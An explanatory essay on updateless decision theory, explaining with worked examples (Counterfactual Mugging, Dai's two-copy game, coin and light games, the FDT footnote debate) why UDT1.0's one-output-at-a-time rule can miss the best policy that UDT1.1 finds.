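# Why UDT1.0 can fail to coordinate its actions across situations

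## What does UDT1.0 tell an agent to do?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In most theories of choice, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes, then takes the action with the best expected result. An agent that follows UDT instead evaluates its options using the beliefs it held before it observed anything. Dai changed the theory in February 2010, after he found that the first version could pick actions that look right individually but work badly together. The first version is now called UDT1.0, and its replacement is UDT1.1.

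An agent's prior is the probability it assigns to each way the world might be before it observes anything. An observation is any information the agent receives after that. A situation is a history of observations at which the agent has to act, whether or not that history ever occurs. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. For example, "take the umbrella" is an action, and "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it" is a policy covering two situations. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Prior expected utility takes those probabilities from the prior. A predictor is anything that sets outcomes according to what the agent does, or would do, in some situation, such as a computer that simulates the agent or a neighbour who knows the agent well.

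### Why an agent might refuse to update

An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella has no reason to refuse to update on the weather it sees. If the sky is grey, what the agent would have done under a clear sky doesn't affect whether it gets wet. This changes when there are predictors, because what the agent would do in one situation can then determine its payoff in another.

Vladimir Nesov gave the standard example in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. With small stakes it goes like this. Omega, the forum's stock name for a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $10. On heads it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money. Judged from before the toss, the two policies are worth:

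- Pay on tails: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
- Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

An agent that updates on seeing tails gives tails a probability of 1. Paying would lose it $10 and refusing would lose it nothing, so it refuses. But Omega predicted this choice, so such an agent gets nothing on heads either. Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950 in expectation before the coin is flipped. He also stipulated that the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't sign a contract beforehand.

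Some readers objected that the coin has landed, the game will not repeat, and the $10 buys nothing. One commenter answered that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, which you do while both outcomes are open, then you had better pay when tails comes up. A more interesting objection adds a second predictor, No-mega, which rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega pays them $100, and the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Then a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of 45(1 − p) dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 100p dollars. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%, the threshold that another commenter derived for stakes in the same ratio. So whether an agent should pay depends on its prior, and an agent that starts out with p above this threshold should refuse.

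LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* treats the mugging as a case of dynamic inconsistency: an agent that could commit early would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it later makes. The two leading theories of choice, causal and evidential decision theory, both have this problem. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by expected utility conditional on taking them. Agents of either kind refuse to pay once they have seen tails. An evidential agent would commit to paying at any point before it sees the coin, provided it believes its decision is correlated with Omega's simulation. A causal agent would commit only before Omega scans it, since nothing it does after the scan can affect the prediction.

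The argument also works without a mind-reading machine. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates it with a card game. A player holds a high or a low card, and she loses more money the more likely her opponent thinks it is that the card is high. When her card is low, she would like to show it. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses 50¢ on average. If she never shows a card, she loses 25¢ on average. According to the survey, this game is equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging.

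How an agent would act in a situation can matter even when it prevents that situation from arising. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a trading agent and a researcher who can predict it. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires him over $100 million within a day, and he releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent less than refusing, so a causal agent pays. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand, because the researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

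Threats in game theory follow the same pattern. Suppose Alice threatens to beat up Bob if he steals from her, though carrying out the threat would leave her worse off. "Alice retaliates against theft, and Bob does not steal" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Bob would lose by stealing, and Alice never has to retaliate. Subgame perfection, a standard further requirement, rules out this equilibrium because once Bob has stolen, Alice does better to let it go. UDT drops that requirement. According to LessWrong, it can be rational for Alice to be someone who follows through, if Bob is unlikely to steal from such people.

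### Dai's algorithm

Dai posed the problem from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, which has source code S. The algorithm receives an input string X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. The question is what follows if S returns Y on X rather than some other string Z.

The direct consequence of choosing Y is that any program that calls S with input X gets Y back and continues running with it. The choice also has what Dai called logical consequences. A program might never call S but call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S on the same input. Choosing Y for S also determines what that subroutine returns on X. A perfect predictor's simulation of the agent is such a subroutine. Its output must match the agent's, even though the agent does not cause it.

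The procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* then runs as follows.

1. The designer gives S a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each is a way the whole universe might be, and the ones that matter have S, or something logically tied to S, somewhere inside them. A run of program Pi produces an execution history Ei.
2. The designer also gives S a utility function U, which puts a number on each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, this comes down to a probability for each program and a utility for each run. Those probabilities play the part of the prior, and no later step changes them.
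3. An input X arrives. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition" gives a probability P_Y to every combination of histories, on the supposition that S returns Y on input X.
4. For each Y, S adds up P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) over all the combinations, and it returns the output Y* with the highest total.

Step 3 is the most important step and the least specified. The agent cannot run the world programs to see what happens, because they depend on a decision it has not yet made, and it does not know every mathematical fact about them. Dai assumed a subroutine that forms reasonable beliefs about these facts and left its workings as an open problem. He also called maximising expected utility under this kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement from 2011, McAllister writes the mathematical intuition as a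 function M(X, Y, E) and requires only that, for each input and output, the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1.

Dai applied the procedure to Counterfactual Mugging, with the sides of the coin swapped and the agent starting with $100. If S returns "give $100" when asked, the agent ends with $0 if the coin lands one way and, assuming a perfect predictor, $10,100 if it lands the other, for an average of $5,050. If S returns a refusal, the agent ends with $100 either way. Giving therefore averages $4,950 more, which matches Nesov's figure.

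The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for the agent to pay. In the $10 and $100 version, let p be the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to a prediction of "pays" if the agent pays, and q the probability it gives if the agent refuses. Paying is then worth 50p − 5 dollars and refusing is worth 50q dollars, so the agent pays whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.1. A predictor that is right 56% of the time about both payers and refusers is accurate enough, since p is then 0.56 and q is 0.44.

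A UDT agent still responds to what it sees. Another of Dai's examples has an urn with five red balls and five white. Before each draw, the agent reports a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its reports. The best report is the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red, and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updates after every draw gives the same answers. The UDT agent reaches them without updating because the report it makes after two reds affects the score only in runs that begin with two reds. All the other runs add the same amount to every option's total, so they don't affect which report is best. On this view, updating is a shortcut that works when the agent's output in one situation makes no difference in any other.

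In the discussion under the post, Dai credited Nesov with the central idea of solving Counterfactual Mugging by not updating, and claimed only the clearer formulation for himself. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* has a similar scenario, wrote in the same discussion that he too had argued for keeping the original coin-flip probabilities.

### One output at a time

The difference between UDT1.0 and its neighbours is easiest to see with the rules side by side. Write U for utility, E for expectation under the prior, o for what the agent has observed, a for an action, and π for a policy, so that π(o) is the action the policy assigns to situation o. The three rules, adapted from the ones LessWrong gives, are:

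- Evidential decision theory: having observed o, take the action a with the highest E(U | the agent does a, and o is the case).
- UDT1.0: having observed o, take the action a with the highest E(U | π(o) = a).
- UDT1.1: find the policy π* with the highest E(U | the agent's policy is π*), then, having observed o, take the action π*(o).

The first rule uses o as evidence. The second uses it only to identify which of the algorithm's outputs the agent is choosing. Under the third, the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single output.

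An agent could make the last of those changes without the first, but that would not help with the mugging. If the agent sees tails, updates on it and only then compares policies, it finds that "pay on tails" costs $10 and "refuse on tails" costs nothing, so it refuses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because selecting a policy while conditioning on observations does not have the desired effect.

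UDT1.0 makes the first change and stops there. What it has the agent suppose is "my algorithm returns this output on this input", and that supposition is silent about every other input. Imagine an agent that must go left or right if it sees a red light, and left or right if it sees a green one. It has four policies. On seeing red, a UDT1.0 agent compares only two suppositions, left on red and right on red, and each of them fits two policies that differ on green. To get a number for "left on red", something has to say how likely each of the two is. If the mathematical intuition is coherent, the calculation comes to this:

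prior expected utility of a in situation o = the sum, over all policies π with π(o) = a, of (probability of π, supposing π(o) = a) × (prior expected utility of π)

The agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting outcomes by its guesses about what it would do in other situations. It can only estimate those other actions, because the rule doesn't let it choose them.

The gap does not affect Counterfactual Mugging, because the agent acts only if the coin lands tails. "Pays on tails" is therefore already a complete policy, and there is nothing left to estimate. This may be part of why nobody noticed the problem at first.

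The 2009 discussion also mixes the two ways of choosing. For the urn, Dai mentioned a brute-force alternative in which the agent generates random functions from histories to predictions and keeps one that scores well, which is a search over policies. In the comments he suggested another algorithm, which would work out the lookup table its creator would have wanted, with an entry for every possible input, and return the entry for X. He asked how that algorithm related to the updateless one and left the question open. Nesov, also in the comments, described his own approach as maximising expected utility over "a choice of strategy as a whole". But the procedure in the post optimises only Y for the input X it has received.

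Dai acknowledged the mismatch in February 2010. He wrote that when explaining how UDT1.0 solved various problems, he had often talked as though it found the best overall function from inputs to outputs and then looked up the output for its input, although he had never defined it that way. He had assumed that optimising each output separately would produce the global optimum. He had some reason to think so, because the same algorithm produces all the outputs. Supposing that it returns Y here should therefore give information about what it returns elsewhere, which the mathematical intuition is meant to take into account. He then found an apparent counterexample, a game in which two copies of one agent get paid only if they choose differently.

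## Which problems does UDT1.0 get wrong, and do they need more than one agent?

In Dai's game, Omega tells an agent that there are now two copies of it, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and has to choose option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

There are four possible policies:

| On input 1 | On input 2 | Each copy gets |
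|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Anyone planning for both copies in advance would just pick one of the two policies that pay. UDT1.0 doesn't plan for both copies. On input 1 it compares "the algorithm returns A on input 1" with "the algorithm returns B on input 1", and to put a value on either it needs a belief about what the algorithm returns on input 2. Dai went through the two simplest beliefs it could have:

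- Returning A on input 1 implies A on input 2. By symmetry, B on input 1 implies B on input 2. The copies then match whatever happens, so both options are worth $0.
- Returning A on input 1 implies B on input 2. By symmetry, B on input 1 implies A on input 2. Both options are now worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well return A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, so the copies match and get nothing.

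Probabilities between these extremes don't help. Let r be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, and suppose that r is the same whichever option this copy takes. Then A and B are each worth 10(1 − r) dollars. They tie for every value of r, so the agent needs a tie-breaker, such as taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Both copies run the same code, so they use the same tie-breaker and both choose A.

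### Is it only a problem with ties?

Several readers of Dai's post thought the game was easy. One said that as copy 1 he would choose A, because the natural pairing of 1 with A and 2 with B had occurred to him and would probably occur to his copy too. Another rejected the appeal to symmetry because getting a 1 and getting a 2 are different inputs.

Dai replied that they had missed the point. A person can obviously win this game, but Dai was asking whether an algorithm that has to handle every decision problem it might meet could find the answer from logical correlation alone. Logical correlation is the dependence between the outputs of instances that run the same or related algorithms. The natural pairing also relies on Omega using familiar labels. Another commenter pointed out that Omega could name the options with two nonsense words and list them in a different order for each copy.

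The designer could build the pairing into the tie-breaker anyway, so that copy 1 takes the first option in a tie and copy 2 takes the second. This wins Dai's game, but it fails if the rules change so that the copies get $10 each for making the *same* choice. With symmetric beliefs the options tie again, and the tie-breaker produces one A and one B, which pays nothing, while plain alphabetical order would have won. To know which tie-breaker to use, the agent has to know which combinations of outputs pay, which requires comparing policies.

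UDT1.1 compares whole policies, and "A on 1, B on 2" ties with "B on 1, A on 2". The shared tie-breaker that makes UDT1.0 fail in this game helps UDT1.1, because it leads both copies to choose the same policy. That policy gives them different options, so they win.

The numbers are essential here, because no deterministic policy can make an agent and its copy act differently if they have the same input. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a similar-looking game in which someone keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The original agent always loses, and UDT1.1 would lose too if it had the same input as its copy. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the game as unfair to that agent. Dai's game isn't unfair in this way, because a winning policy is available to the agent, but UDT1.0 doesn't find it.

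Randomising would partly solve the problem. If each copy tosses its own fair coin, their choices differ half the time, so each gets $5 on average. But the copies could guarantee $10 each by using their numbers to choose different actions.

A commenter in a later discussion argued that ties aren't the main problem. Suppose "A on 1, B on 2" pays each copy $12 and the reverse still pays $10. There is now a single best policy, but the commenter held that UDT1.0 still can't find it. He had in mind a version of the theory that acts on proofs and, on input 1, looks for a proof that if the algorithm returns A on input 1, the payoff will be some definite amount. No such proof is readily available, because the payoff also depends on what the algorithm returns on input 2.

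If the agent uses probabilities, though, breaking the tie can be enough to coordinate the copies. Suppose each copy thinks the other will choose differently with probability d, whichever option it takes itself. Copy 1 then values A at 12d dollars and B at 10d, while copy 2 values B at 12d and A at 10d. As long as d is above zero, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they get $12 each.

The same commenter gave another example where the two versions differ even more. An experimenter puts Alice and Bob, who run the same algorithm, in separate rooms and tells each which of two buttons to press. The instructions may differ. If both obey, both get $500. If only one obeys, both get $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. A proof-based UDT1.0 agent gets stuck here too, since "everyone who hears 'press 1' obeys" doesn't determine what happens to someone who hears "press 2". An agent that uses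 probabilities should have no trouble, because obeying is worth at least $100 whatever the other person does, and disobeying is worth at most $100.

Which problems UDT1.0 gets wrong depends partly on how someone fills in the mathematical intuition, the part of the theory that Dai left open. An agent that needs proofs gets more problems wrong than one that can work with a rough guess. A game with one clearly best policy that a probabilistic agent still misses would be a more convincing example.

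### The coin game

LessWrong's reference entry on UDT describes a game like this. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets the agent choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

The best policy is to choose $20 whatever the coin shows, which pays $20 for certain. Always choosing $10 pays $10, and the two policies that depend on the coin pay nothing.

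Now suppose the coin shows heads and the agent follows UDT1.0. Call the instance that sees tails its twin. The agent compares two amounts:

- value of choosing $20 = 20 × P(twin chooses $20, given that the agent chooses $20)
- value of choosing $10 = 10 × P(twin chooses $10, given that the agent chooses $10)

The agent doesn't update on seeing heads, but this doesn't change the calculation. If the coin had landed tails, the twin would be choosing for real and the heads instance would be simulated, but the same pair of choices would pay the same amount. So the agent takes the $20 only if the first value is larger than the second.

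If the agent treats the two choices as independent, its choice depends only on p, the probability that the twin chooses $20. It chooses $20 if 20p is more than 10(1 − p), which is when p is above one third.

Suppose p is 0.3. Choosing $20 is worth $20 × 0.3 = $6, and choosing $10 is worth $10 × 0.7 = $7, so the agent chooses $10. If it has the same belief about the heads instance when it sees tails, it makes the same calculation and chooses $10 again. The choices agree, but the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

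The agent couldn't tell from this outcome that it had made a mistake. It thought its twin would probably choose $10, and its twin does. Given that, switching to $20 on heads alone would have left it with nothing. The belief leads to the behaviour that confirms it, so playing again wouldn't necessarily correct the belief.

How pessimistic the agent must be to settle for the smaller prize depends on the sizes of the two prizes. If the choices are independent, it settles when it puts the chance of its twin choosing the larger prize below a certain threshold, which is the smaller prize divided by the sum of the two. For prizes of $1 and $20, the threshold is about 5%. For $19 and $20, it is about 49%, so an agent that leans even slightly towards expecting its twin to choose $19 will choose $19 too, though the loss is then small.

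The agent can also do worse than settling for the smaller prize. Go back to $10 and $20, and suppose its prior treats the two choices as independent but gives them different odds: a 50% chance that it chooses $20 on tails, and a 20% chance that it chooses $20 on heads. Then:

- On heads, choosing $20 is worth 20 × 0.5 = $10 and choosing $10 is worth 10 × 0.5 = $5, so it chooses $20.
- On tails, choosing $20 is worth 20 × 0.2 = $4 and choosing $10 is worth 10 × 0.8 = $8, so it chooses $10.

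The choices differ, so the agent gets nothing however the coin lands. It has a single coherent prior and makes no arithmetic errors. This time the prior predicts the agent's behavior poorly, since it gives only a 20% chance to the choice the agent actually makes on heads.

The agent can coordinate if it thinks its choice is correlated with its twin's. Suppose it thinks its twin will probably do whatever it does, with P(twin chooses $20, given that the agent does) = 0.8 and P(twin chooses $10, given that the agent does) = 0.8. Choosing $20 is then worth $16 and choosing $10 is worth $8, so it chooses $20 on both faces and gets the full amount. The same happens for any probability of a match r above zero, as long as r is the same for both choices, because the agent is comparing 20r with 10r.

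The same kind of belief doesn't help in Dai's game, which rewards choosing differently. If an agent thinks each option is equally likely to match its copy's choice, the options tie, and if it is certain its copy will do as it does, it expects $0 from every option. UDT1.0 needs the right beliefs about its other instances to win the coin game. The reference entry says only that UDT1.0 *can* choose the $10, depending on its prior. UDT1.1, if it likes money, always chooses $20.

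### The footnote in the functional decision theory paper

Both games involve an agent and some kind of twin, but UDT1.0 can also be at risk when there is only one agent. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed roughly the opposite in their paper, that it is only at risk when there are several.

Functional decision theory, or FDT, is a close relative of UDT. It has an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as follows:

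FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is utility. "Do" means setting the function's output to a and working out what changes. The graph replaces Dai's mathematical intuition. As in UDT1.0, the agent uses x only to identify the one output it is choosing.

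In 2010, Dai suspected that timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, had the same bug as UDT1.0, but he said he didn't understand it well enough to be sure. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote to their paper that their preferred version of FDT considers policies rather than actions, which "makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in the problems they discuss. They later add that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in multi-agent dilemmas, and that they left it out for simplicity.

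They do solve some hard problems one action at a time. In the transparent Newcomb problem, box A holds $1,000, and a predictor with 99% accuracy puts $1,000,000 in box B if it predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Both boxes are transparent. The agent might see box B full or empty, so a policy has to cover two situations, and an agent that sees a full box has to guess what it would do if it saw an empty one. Let q be the probability that it would then take box A. Its options on seeing the full box are worth:

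- Leave box A: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Leaving box A is better by at least $979,010 for every value of q. As in the coin game, the calculation includes a guess about the other situation, but here no guess can change which choice is better.

One critic on LessWrong called the paper a downgrade from UDT because its main formula leaves out the policy repair, and said the footnote was wrong to limit the repair to multi-agent problems. Soares replied that he knew of no case that needed the repair without involving some sort of coordination between agents, and he asked to hear of any. He added that he and others used to credit policy selection with many results that actually come from not updating. For instance, an FDT agent can refuse blackmail while choosing only one action.

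He got a counterexample. There is some mathematical fact O, either 0 or 1, which the agent will learn and currently thinks is equally likely to be either. Once it knows O, it takes action 0 or action 1. A predictor knows the agent's source code but doesn't know O. It predicts x, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and y, the probability that it takes action 1 if O is 1. The agent's utility depends only on these predictions:

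utility = x − 100(x − y)²

If the agent has to act deterministically and the predictions are correct, its four policies are worth:

| If O is 0 | If O is 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | Action 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | Action 1 | 1 |
| Action 1 | Action 0 | −99 |
| Action 0 | Action 1 | −100 |

Choosing action 1 both times is the best policy. But suppose the agent treats its two outputs as independent and gives each a 40% chance of being action 1. If it learns that O is 0, it values action 1 at 1 − 100 × 0.6 = −59 and action 0 at −100 × 0.4 = −40, so it takes action 0. If it learns that O is 1, it again values action 0 more highly, by 20. It therefore takes action 0 in both situations and gets 0 instead of 1.

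Letting UDT1.0 randomise doesn't fix this. With the same expectations, it would set x to 0.405 and y to 0.4, for a utility of about 0.40. An agent that compares policies would set both to 1.

This problem has only one agent in any ordinary sense. Nobody copies it, and it acts once. The predictor might simulate the agent or only reason about its code. Since O is a mathematical fact, one of the two situations is logically impossible, though the agent doesn't know in advance which one.

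Soares agreed that this refuted the claim as he had put it, and said he hadn't thought of framing such problems in terms of predictors. He then proposed the weaker claim that policy selection matters only in problems that can be transformed into multi-agent problems where the winning strategy requires the agents to coordinate "logically-before" they make their observations. To test a problem, he asked whether he would need to meet beforehand with all the instances of himself in it, or whether each instance could decide on its own after seeing its observation.

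### Does a simulated twin count as another agent?

Another commenter in the same discussion gave three versions of what is essentially Dai's game. In each, the rooms are red or blue and the buttons are A and B.

| Version | Who chooses | When it pays $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Two people, one in a red room and one in a blue room | They press different buttons (each gets $100) |
| Amnesia | One person, on two consecutive days in different-coloured rooms, with no memory of the day before | The person presses different buttons on the two days |
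| Prediction | One person in one room | The person presses a different button from the one a predictor says they would press in a room of the other colour |

"A in the red room, B in the blue room" wins in all three versions. UDT1.0 does the same calculation in each, provided that the two people in the coordination version run the same algorithm. In the red room, A is worth $100 times the probability that the algorithm returns B in the blue room, given that it returns A in the red room. This calculation doesn't depend on how many people there are or whether the blue room exists.

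If a simulated twin counts as another agent, the coin game is a multi-agent problem, which is consistent with the original footnote. But Counterfactual Mugging and the transparent Newcomb problem then become multi-agent problems too, since Omega and the predictor can also simulate the agent, and UDT1.0 gets both right. Counting this way makes "multi-agent" too broad to help much in identifying which problems need the repair. It also leaves unclear who the second agent is when a predictor reasons about source code without running it.

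If a simulated twin isn't another agent, the footnote is false, because the coin game and the prediction version both have a single agent and UDT1.0 can fail in both.

Soares's weaker claim avoids this problem because it defines a multi-agent problem by what winning requires. But if a problem is multi-agent whenever the agent's instances have to settle their outputs together in advance, then it's nearly true by definition that choosing outputs together only matters in multi-agent problems. His test is still useful, but it counts instances whose outputs have to fit together, and one agent can have many such instances.

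Whether we describe a problem as having one agent or several affects who gets the blame. When two separate people fail to coordinate, each can say that they did their best given what they expected of the other, so the failure looks like a problem for game theory. A person alone in a red room can't say this about a predictor's model of what they would do in a blue room, because their own decision rule produced both outputs. That rule lost them money, which is a failure by their own standards. Dai seems to have viewed even his game between two copies this way. He took it to show that logical correlation isn't always enough "even in the single-player case", which made him doubt that logical correlation could produce fair outcomes between agents with different preferences.

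A later LessWrong post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues that UDT really makes sense in games with only one agent and no unusual uncertainty about logic, and that it has failed to generalise to games with several agents. This is nearly the opposite of the footnote, which says that the benefit of choosing policies arises in multi-agent problems. The two claims are compatible if they count different things as agents. The post seems to be talking about separate players, who may not share a prior or want the same outcome. The footnote's dilemmas can include several instances of one algorithm, which all want the same outcome and so can safely follow one plan.

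Leaving the repair in a footnote also confused people. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, another LessWrong post, considers games in which an agent and its deterministic clone get different roles after the cloning. It argues that an FDT agent who knew such a game was coming would switch to UDT, and attributes this to FDT's updating on the role the agent gets. A commenter then pointed to the footnote and argued that simpler versions of both theories have the problem, and that having the function return a policy instead of an action fixes it in both. This diagnosis fits the paper's formula better, since the formula doesn't condition on what the agent has seen. The post's author added a note saying that the criticism applies to FDT as the paper formulates it but not necessarily to the preferred version, and was a little disappointed that the paper hadn't used that version.

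## Why can the best action in every situation make a poor policy?

Suppose a predictor knows what an agent would do in each of four situations, and the agent has two possible actions in each. The agent then has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies, and the predictor can assign a different payoff to each, without following any pattern. For example, the predictor could reward an action in the first situation only if the agent would take the same action in the third and the opposite action in the fourth. The best action in the first situation would then depend on what the agent does in the others. Dai's game and the coin game are smaller examples of the same kind, with two situations and four policies each.

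Anyone who takes UDT seriously has reason to take such tables seriously too. If Omega can predict what an agent would do in one situation that never arises, it can presumably do so for four and base the payout on the combination of actions.

### How an action elsewhere can matter

An agent's action in one situation can affect how well it does in others in three ways: through later events, through earlier events that depended on a prediction of the action, and through branches that didn't occur. A branch is one way events could have gone, such as a coin landing heads.

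In the familiar case, an action's value depends on later events. Suppose a driver will reach a second junction if she drives on at the first. Turning off at the first is worth $1 to her, turning off at the second is worth nothing, and driving past both is worth $2. If s is the probability that she'll drive on at the second junction, then driving on at the first is worth 2s dollars. So she should drive on at the first only if s is above one half, meaning she is more likely than not to drive on at the second. Otherwise she should turn off and take the $1.

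In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a standard problem in this literature, a man's policy affects what happens before he acts on it. He is stranded in the desert, and a passing motorist who is very good at reading people will take him to town only if she predicts that he'll pay her $10,000 when they arrive. Paying gains him nothing once he is in town, but if he is someone who would refuse, she leaves him in the desert. Whether he should be someone who pays also depends on what he would do if she left him there. The lift is worth far more than $10,000 if he would die without it, but it might not be if he would walk to a well and get home on his own.

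Predictions of an agent's choice can also give it a reason not to pay. In a problem called XOR Blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent would respond to the letter by sending $100. An agent that would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $199 on average. An agent that would refuse gets it 1% of the time and loses $100 on average, so refusing is the better policy.

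Counterfactual Mugging is an example of the third route, since paying on tails earns the agent $100 on heads. The value of that $100 depends on what the agent does with it. If the agent would immediately lose the money in a rigged card game, paying $10 on tails is a waste.

### The instances as players

We can treat each instance of the agent as a separate player in a game. Each player picks an action for its own situation without talking to the others, and their actions together make up the agent's policy. If the agent follows UDT, all the players want the same thing, because they judge the policy by the same utility function and prior. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) calls this a common-payoff game, where all players always receive the same payoff.

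The instances of an agent that updates don't share this. Suppose Omega runs Counterfactual Mugging on both sides of the coin. However the coin lands, Omega asks the agent for $10, and it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| On heads | On tails | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $90 | $90 | $90 |
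| Pay | Refuse | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse | Pay | $100 | −$10 | $45 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that sees heads and updates on it cares only about what it gets if the coin lands heads. If it treats its action on tails as fixed, refusing saves it $10 whatever that action is. The same reasoning applies if it sees tails, so it refuses in both cases and gets nothing. Its two instances are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are selfish than when neither is.

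Both of UDT's instances care about the average. Each payment adds $45 to it, regardless of what the other instance does, so both pay and the agent gets $90. The instances have no conflict of interest because they don't update. But players who want the same outcome can still fail to reach it if the right move for each depends on what the others do.

### Why the best policy passes a test that worse ones also pass

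A globally optimal policy has the highest prior expected utility of all policies. A locally optimal policy is one that no change of action in a single situation would improve. In the game between instances, that makes it a Nash equilibrium. Every globally optimal policy is also locally optimal, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If π* is globally optimal, no policy has a higher prior expected utility than π*.
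2. Changing π* in one situation produces another policy, so by line 1 the change can't be an improvement.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* credits this "obvious point" to Marschak and Radner, who made it about teams in 1972. The proof depends on the players sharing a payoff. In the two-sided mugging, paying both times gives the best average, but it isn't an equilibrium between instances that update, because each would gain $10 by refusing.

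The forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* draws an optimistic conclusion from the same fact. If everyone in a common-payoff game follows the best joint plan, nobody has a reason to depart from it, so each player can do their own part. One reader objected that this may be unwise if the other players have already settled on a different plan, and the author agreed that the argument only justifies *assuming* that they will follow the best one. Another reader pointed out that players who choose unilaterally can end up in a poor equilibrium, as UDT1.0 can.

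A four-way version of the coin game shows how this can happen. A predictor picks a red, green, blue or yellow light at random and shows it to the agent, which presses button X or Y. The predictor also works out what the agent would have pressed under each of the other three lights. It pays $20 if all four choices are X, $10 if all four are Y, and nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Number of such policies | Payoff | Best payoff after one change | Locally optimal? |
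|---|---|---|---|---|
| X under all four lights | 1 | $20 | $0 | Yes |
| X under three, Y under one | 4 | $0 | $20 | No |
| X under two, Y under two | 6 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| X under one, Y under three | 4 | $0 | $10 | No |
| Y under all four lights | 1 | $10 | $0 | Yes |

Eight of the 16 policies are locally optimal, meaning that no change to a single answer would increase the payoff, but only one of them is globally optimal. Always pressing Y pays $10. Changing any one answer would lose that $10, and the agent would have to change all four to get the maximum of $20. The six policies that press each button twice pay nothing, and changing one answer wouldn't help.

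Suppose the agent started with one of the 16 policies at random and changed one answer at a time, keeping only changes that raised the payoff. Five of the starting policies would lead to $20, five would lead to $10, and six would stay at $0. The agent would average about $9.38.

Letting the instances randomise adds equilibria, some of them bad. If each presses X with about 44% probability, none can gain by changing alone, and the agent gets $1.73 on average. The main theorem in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* covers games like this one, where the players are interchangeable. If they all use the same strategy, and no small change to that shared strategy would help, then no player can gain by changing alone. The guarantee is useful, but always pressing Y satisfies it too.

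### Where UDT1.0 ends up

The policy UDT1.0 ends up with depends on what it expects itself to do under the lights it doesn't see, because it doesn't search through policies one change at a time.

An agent might treat its four answers as independent and give each the same probability p of being X. Pressing X is then worth 20p³ dollars, since the other three answers all have to be X. Pressing Y is worth 10(1 − p)³ dollars. The agent presses X if p is above about 44%. If p is 50%, X is worth $2.50 and Y is worth $1.25, so it presses X under every light and gets $20. If p is 40%, X is worth $1.28 and Y is worth $2.16, so it presses Y under every light and gets $10.

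The corresponding threshold in the coin game, with two situations and the same prizes, was one third. It moves towards one half as the number of situations grows, because more of the agent's other answers have to match. Even an enormous prize may then not be enough to make the agent choose X. In a game with ten lights, the prize might be $1,000,000 for all X and $10 for all Y. An agent that gives each answer a 20% chance of being X values X at about 51 cents and Y at about $1.34, so it chooses Y and gets $10.

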